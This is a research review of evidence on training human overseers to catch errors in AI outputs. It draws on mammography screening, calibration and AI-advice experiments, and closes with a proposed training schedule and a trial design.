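Feedback on known cases also teaches people how common the flaws are. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. Within each block of 360 images, the share of abnormal cells dropped from 50% to 20%. After the drop, people became significantly more reluctant to report an abnormal cell only if they got feedback on every image, as in several experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite. Feedback did not affect d′ in either group.

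Novices remained reluctant to call cells abnormal after the feedback ended. Those who had the feedback block first began the next block with a c of 0.89, even though half of the cells were again abnormal. Those who started without feedback had a c of 0.04. For someone with a d′ of 0.7, roughly the novices' level, this difference would raise the share of abnormal cells missed from 38% to 71%.

Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which feedback on a set with many targets instead made people more willing to report one. This might partly explain what happened to the Vietnamese radiologists, who trained on a set in which more than a third of the women had cancer, compared with less than 1% in real screening. Anyone who trains overseers on a set with many flaws should therefore expect them to reject more afterwards, and should decide in advance whether the job needs that.

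### From the test set to the clinic

Readers' scores on test sets are somewhat related to their performance at work. Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the areas under the ROC curve of 447 British readers with their screening records. Readers who caught many cancers at work had larger areas than those who caught few and raised many false alarms. But this doesn't show that taking the tests improved anyone's performance.

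In *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024) followed 41 Australian readers. The readers' median detection rate was 55.2 cancers per 10,000 women in the two years before their first test set and 61.6 in the two years after it (p = 0.06). Twenty-eight readers improved and 13 got worse.

| Median test score | Readers who improved | Readers who got worse |
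|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 92.5% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 33.5% | 17% |
| d′, from the medians | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| c, from the medians | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and the ROC area didn't predict who would improve. Those who improved were more willing to recall women. They may have found more cancers at work just by recalling more women, but the study doesn't report how recall rates changed. A typical reader in the study would find only about 40 cancers in two years, so chance alone would make the detection rate vary by 8 or 9 per 10,000, nearly as much as the typical improvement.

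Earlier work by the same team is more encouraging. Qenam and colleagues report that readers who took test sets later found more cancers while recalling fewer women, which a change of threshold can't explain. In another comparison, they did better than colleagues who hadn't taken any. But the readers weren't randomised, and those who signed up may have been keener to improve.

Showing people their own record seems to do little by itself. Carney, Abraham and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of an educational intervention designed to reduce unnecessary recall*, randomly assigned US radiologists to take a one-hour online course either immediately or later. The course compared their recall and detection rates with those of their peers and national benchmarks, explained how rare cancer was among their patients, and asked them to set goals. Recall rates at work did not fall. After adjustment, the odds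 of a recall were about 12% higher among radiologists who took the course than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.27). That comparison included only 31 radiologists, so it could have missed a small benefit.

Repeated audits may work better. *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance* reports that auditors in the Dutch screening programme advised groups of radiologists to change their recall rates for first-time screening 24 times, and the rate moved as advised 17 times. About 12 would have done so by chance, and an unusually high or low rate tends to drift back towards the average anyway. Even if the advice worked, it only moved the radiologists' threshold for recall.

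A systematic review covered by Health Imaging in *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* found that extra training raised the hit rate on test sets in every study that measured it, and reduced false alarms in three quarters of the studies that measured false alarms. The training programmes varied too much for the reviewers to say which kind works best.

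For an organisation with a limited training budget, the medical evidence favours giving overseers many practice cases with known answers, and an explanation after each, over teaching them to rate their confidence. Practice can improve detection, at least on test sets. None of the diagnostic trials clearly showed that people got better at recognising which of their own answers were wrong, least of all on hard cases. Until some training does that, choosing cases for a second reader partly by features such as length or rarity would be safer than waiting for the first reader to feel unsure.

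## Does calibration training carry over to reviewing AI outputs?

Training can carry over to new items of the same kind, as when a radiologist practises on one set of mammograms and then does better on another. It can also carry over to a new domain, as when practice on general-knowledge questions makes someone better calibrated about football. Finally, it can carry over from judging one's own answers to judging an AI system's, which is what an overseer does.

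Most training studies in forecasting and medicine tested people on new items, and their calibration on those items often improved. The evidence on new domains is mixed, both from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's practice sessions and from the commercial course for intelligence analysts. Hardly anyone has tested the third kind of transfer.

The third step involves simple arithmetic but different evidence. An overseer who accepts a report they think has a 30% chance of being flawed should be 70% confident in that verdict. But people who answer a question themselves often know whether they remembered the answer or guessed. When they read an AI's answer, they have only its wording, its stated confidence and whatever they can check, and a guess may read as smoothly as a well-founded answer. Someone could therefore learn to notice their own guesses without getting better at noticing the AI's.

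### Learning what an AI's confidence means

People can learn to judge an AI's answers by practising on them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials each. On each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI picked as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. Then they learned the answer. The animation contained equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

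The AI was right half the time. For one group, its confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. For two other groups, its confidence was just as informative but too high or too low overall. For the fourth group, the signal was reversed, so low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

The table compares the first ten trials with the last ten. A hit means rejecting a wrong answer, and d′ is calculated from the average rates.

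| Confidence signal | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% to 86% | 52% to 82% | 28% to 10% | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Too high | 55% to 87% | 38% to 81% | 28% to 8% | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Reversed | 42% to 69% | 32% to 65% | 49% to 27% | −0.4 to 1.0 |

When confidence was too low, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. People rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they hadn't just become more suspicious.

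Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two moving parts: general trust in the AI (b) and the weight a person gives to its confidence (w). If the AI states a confidence s, the person believes that it is right with probability v:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(s/(1 − s))

After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both parts:

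new b = b + α₁(g − v)

new w = w + α₂(g − v) × ln(s/(1 − s))

The learning rates α₁ and α₂ set the size of the adjustment, and they can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

The average person started with a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69. When the AI's stated confidence was 90%, this person believed it had an 89% chance of being right. If the AI was wrong, the learning rates estimated for the group whose AI was overconfident would reduce b to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI's stated confidence was 90%, the person would believe it had an 82% chance of being right. The mistake would also lower trust in the AI's less confident answers. At a stated confidence of 50%, the person's estimate would fall from 65% to 55%.

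The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those 44% ended with an average w of 0.01, so they seem to have stopped using the AI's confidence without working out that they should reverse it. Those who did learn had a w of −2.15.

The experiment made learning easy in several ways. The AI's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. Feedback was immediate, and about 25 of the 50 answers were wrong, so people had plenty of mistakes to learn from. People had no way to check the answers, whereas an overseer can open the source document or run the code. They judged one AI in one session, so the experiment did not test whether they would have understood a second one more quickly.

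### Learning doubt by watching an AI

People might also learn to express their own uncertainty better by seeing an AI's probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) calls this "AI-assisted decision education", which means using AI to teach judgement rather than to help with the decision at hand. In a preregistered experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

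Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 with no feedback and no AI. The AI was right about 94% of the time, but it had been trained on human probability judgements, and its probabilities were far too underconfident for that accuracy. One group saw these probabilities. A second group saw them after a formula had corrected them, so that most were close to 0% or 100%. A third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

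| What people saw | Change in calibration term | Change in resolution | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | −0.020 | +0.010 | +3.8 points |
| Corrected probabilities | Almost none | About +0.002 | +3.0 points |
| Category only | Almost none | About +0.004 | +2.6 points |

The calibration term (lower is better) fell from about 0.06 to 0.04 in the group that saw cautious probabilities, a clearly larger improvement than in the other two groups. Before seeing the AI, when people in this group said "90%", the cell was a blast roughly 65% of the time. This rose to roughly 77% afterwards.

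This group became more cautious, but there is little evidence that it learned which cells to be cautious about. Its resolution rose, but not reliably more than in the other groups, and accuracy improved by about the same amount in all groups.

The paper also reports a more sensitive check. Someone who moves every judgement towards 50% by the same rule hasn't learned anything about individual cells, and a formula fitted to their answers can reverse the shift. The check therefore used a formula to recalibrate everyone's judgements from before and after training, then compared how widely they spread. Any extra spread that remains after recalibration should come from assigning certainty to the right cells. There was barely any, and no more among people who had seen probabilities than among those who had seen only categories. So people had probably shifted all their judgements by the same rule.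 The check was exploratory and relied on reading a graph, and the intervals for resolution include an extra gain of about 0.015, a quarter of the starting level.

The result is consistent with *As Confidence Aligns*, which found that people's confidence drifts towards an AI's and that the drift lasts. The drift helped here because the novices were overconfident and the AI was cautious. The same display would probably worsen the calibration of people who are already underconfident, as the intelligence analysts were on true-or-false questions.

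A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time has to give its answers high probabilities in most cases, which sets a bad example for a novice who is right 70% of the time. The paper concludes that the best probabilities for teaching may differ from those that best describe the AI, and that designers should disclose any adjustment they make for teaching. An overseer would then see cautious probabilities in training and accurate ones at work.

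### Calibrating people before they see advice

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) came closer to the third kind of transfer. They tried to calibrate people's confidence in their own answers before giving them an AI's advice. Participants predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

They first compared three methods on 241 people, without any AI:

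- People listed reasons why their prediction might be wrong.
- People bet coins on their predictions.
- People made 20 practice predictions, learned after each whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

Listing reasons and getting feedback both reduced calibration error compared with no training, but betting did not reduce it significantly. People without training were more satisfied with their confidence than the two groups that improved, although their confidence was the least accurate. An organisation therefore can't find out who needs the training by asking people.

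Ma and colleagues then gave another 117 people advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. About half did the practice with feedback first. The trained group rejected less of the AI's correct advice, so it had fewer false alarms, but it did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice.

Trained people were more likely to side with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness. When the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right, trained people made more errors than untrained ones. People who know their own limits better have more reason to defer to a confident AI, even when its confidence is misplaced.

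The practice may also have taught people about incomes. The trained group had seen 20 extra profiles with the right answers and was already more accurate than the other group before seeing any advice. That alone could explain much of the improvement.

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), a follow-up, found less benefit. In this study, 159 people received the same type of feedback on 20 predictions. Some then made 20 more alone, and others made them with an AI. Those who worked alone were right 62% of the time during the feedback phase and 60% afterwards, and their calibration error stayed at 0.19. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice improved from 63% to 70%, and their calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.09.

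Most of that improvement came from agreeing with the AI. Nearly everyone in this group was overconfident, and the overconfident people ended up with the AI's answer in 86% of the cases where it was wrong and rejected it in 11% of the cases where it was right. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, their hit rate was 14% and their false-alarm rate was 11%, which gives a d′ of about 0.15 and a c of about 1.15. They could barely tell good advice from bad, and they accepted nearly all of it. Their confidence looked better because it had moved towards the AI's.

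Cau and Spano had no untrained group, so the feedback may have helped in a way that a comparison over time can't show. But any benefit was too small to show up in the next 20 predictions.

The study also measured personality traits. People who enjoy effortful thinking rated their own ability more highly but were no more accurate. People who scored high on open-minded thinking, which includes willingness to weigh evidence against their own view, were more accurate and rejected less of the AI's correct advice. They also seemed to accept more of its incorrect advice, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Open-mindedness may therefore partly reflect less resistance to advice, and a manager who selected overseers for it could end up with people who approve too much.

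Feedback also had no clear effect on self-knowledge in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people. The type 2 area averaged 0.75 for users of an AI assistant who got feedback on their metacognition and 0.70 for those who didn't, and the areas did not differ significantly across the five conditions. The final test had only six questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

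### Asking physicians to judge the AI first

Perhaps people would use advice better if they had to judge it explicitly. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 patient histories and an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses. Half of the lists contained the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

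The physicians who judged the list got 41.5% of the cases right, compared with 46% for the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13, so the difference could be due to chance, but a large benefit is unlikely.

Their answers about the list can fill in the table of four outcomes:

| | Said the diagnosis was missing | Said it was there |
|---|---|---|
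| **List without the right diagnosis** | 36 | 64 |
| **List with the right diagnosis** | 13 | 87 |

Pooled over the ten physicians, this gives a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0.74, so they leaned strongly towards trusting the list. But most of the difficulty was in telling good lists from bad ones. If missing a bad list and rejecting a good one were equally harmful, the best c would be 0, and moving to it would raise the share of correct judgements only from 61.5% to about 65%.

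Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the AI's list of diagnoses correctly, and 20.8% when they hadn't. They suggest that better judgement of the AI could lead to better diagnoses. Medical knowledge could also account for the link, because a physician who recognises the disease will both judge the list and diagnose the case correctly.

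The physicians got no feedback and didn't know how accurate the AI was. The study tested a reminder to think about the AI's reliability, which gave the physicians no new information for judging it.

### Teaching people what the errors look like

Training that describes the errors themselves has had somewhat better results. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling AI-generated images from photographs by clues such as distorted hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while c fell by a non-significant 0.12.

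The paper's headline figure, a 9-point rise in accuracy, is too high. Half of the analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. Accuracy rose by about 1 point in the first group and 10 points in the second, an average of 5.5. The paper treats the 9-point difference between the groups as the effect of the lesson, but it arose because set A was easier. Averaging the two groups also gives a gain of about 3 points on real photographs, rather than 14, and about 8 points on AI-generated images. The d′ result already averages over both orders, so this error doesn't affect it.

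The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the gain. The analysts also judged where an image came from, which is different from judging whether an AI's work is right. Still, this is one of the few cases where a short lesson seems to have improved working professionals' detection.

A lesson can also describe the kinds of questions a particular AI tends to get wrong. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) generated such lessons automatically. The lessons made people more accurate when working with an image-recognition model, but not with a language model on exam questions.

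Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the AI will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting when the AI would fail.

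However, participants saw the same 20 questions both times, so the study didn't test even the first kind of transfer. People got much worse on some subjects. For example, their accuracy at predicting failures on moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit.

General courses on AI may change students' habits more than their ability to detect errors. After the workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students asked follow-up questions after 59% of the vague prompts they had accepted, compared with 28% in the control group. They also judged the AI's answers more accurately, mainly when the prompt was specific. Accuracy alone can't show whether they had learned to detect errors or had become warier.

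### What should block transfer

An overseer's job removes most of the conditions that made learning easy in these experiments.

At work, overseers who aren't told which errors they missed can come to overestimate the AI. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed, and catches 60. If nobody reports the other 40, the overseer will think the AI is wrong 6% of the time instead of 10%, and won't know that their own hit rate is 60%. In Li and Steyvers's model, each unreported mistake counts as a right answer and raises trust in the AI, so more experience could make the overseer worse at reviewing.

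Errors are also rare. Li and Steyvers's participants saw about 25 wrong answers in a few minutes. If 2% of outputs are flawed, an overseer would have to review 1,250 outputs to see 25 flaws, even with perfect feedback. At 20 outputs per working day, that would take about three months. Training on a set with more flaws is quicker, but because of the prevalence effect, people may then use the wrong threshold at work.

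By the end of those three months, the developer may have replaced the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns over a year that an AI's advice on elderly patients is trustworthy. An update that makes the AI better on average but worse for the elderly could make the doctor's decisions worse. Stringham and colleagues found that error patterns differ between models on the same school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had five types of problem on which it failed at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one such type, which accounted for 11% of its errors. The patterns an overseer learns may therefore go out of date, and as models improve, they may also cover fewer of the remaining errors.

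Fluent errors are probably the hardest obstacle. Overseers who practise on clumsy mistakes may learn to look for awkward wording or hesitation, and those clues disappear when the AI's wrong answers are as well written as its right ones. If a model's weakest answers come with its most forceful arguments, fluency becomes a reversed signal, like the one that 44% of people failed to learn. Calibrating the overseer doesn't solve this, since the people Ma and colleagues trained did worse when the AI's confidence was misleading.

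Other skills, such as knowing the subject, comparing each claim with its source and running the code, should last longer because they help with errors from any model. A learned correction such as "I'm usually 15 points too confident" is probably less durable than it looks, because overconfidence depends on how hard the errors are to find, and a new model's errors may be harder to find.

### A training schedule

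Nobody has tested a complete programme for overseers, but the evidence suggests a reasonable order:

1. Give each overseer about 100 outputs with known answers, some easy and some hard, and show them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. One session may be enough, judging by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments. Someone who is underconfident needs the opposite advice from everyone else.
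2. Spend most of the remaining time on outputs from the AI system that the overseers will review, about half of them flawed. Explain the right answer after each one, as in the X-ray training that improved interns' accuracy. Score false alarms as well as hits, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends.
3. Tell overseers how common flaws are at work and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Then check their threshold on a set with fewer flaws.
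4. Repeat a shorter version of the second step whenever the model changes.

An organisation with a few hundred checked outputs can work out how often the AI is right at each confidence level and show overseers that figure, so they don't need to learn what the AI's confidence means by trial and error. The organisation has to redo the calculation for every new model, but this takes much less time than retraining everyone.

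### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have tested whether calibration training helps professionals find errors in AI work in their own field. Such a trial would randomly assign reviewers to three groups. The first would answer questions themselves and get feedback on their confidence, the second would practise finding errors in AI outputs, and the third would spend the same time on a plausible but unrelated course.

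All three groups would then review new AI outputs without feedback, giving a verdict and a confidence rating for each. Some outputs would be sound, and others would contain natural or seeded errors. Several weeks later, the groups would repeat the task with half of the outputs from the old model and half from its successor. The first group's results would show whether learning to judge one's own answers helps in judging an AI's. Comparing results on the two models would show how well the skill lasts when the model is replaced.

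If each test had 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs, the trial would need about 32 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3 gain in d′ from before training to just after it. It would need more if the training's effect varied widely between people, or to detect a modest change in the M-ratio. Each person would take one test before the training, one straight after it and one later, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes per output. The total of 2,400 hours is a lot for a university laboratory but feasible for a company that already employs hundreds of reviewers.
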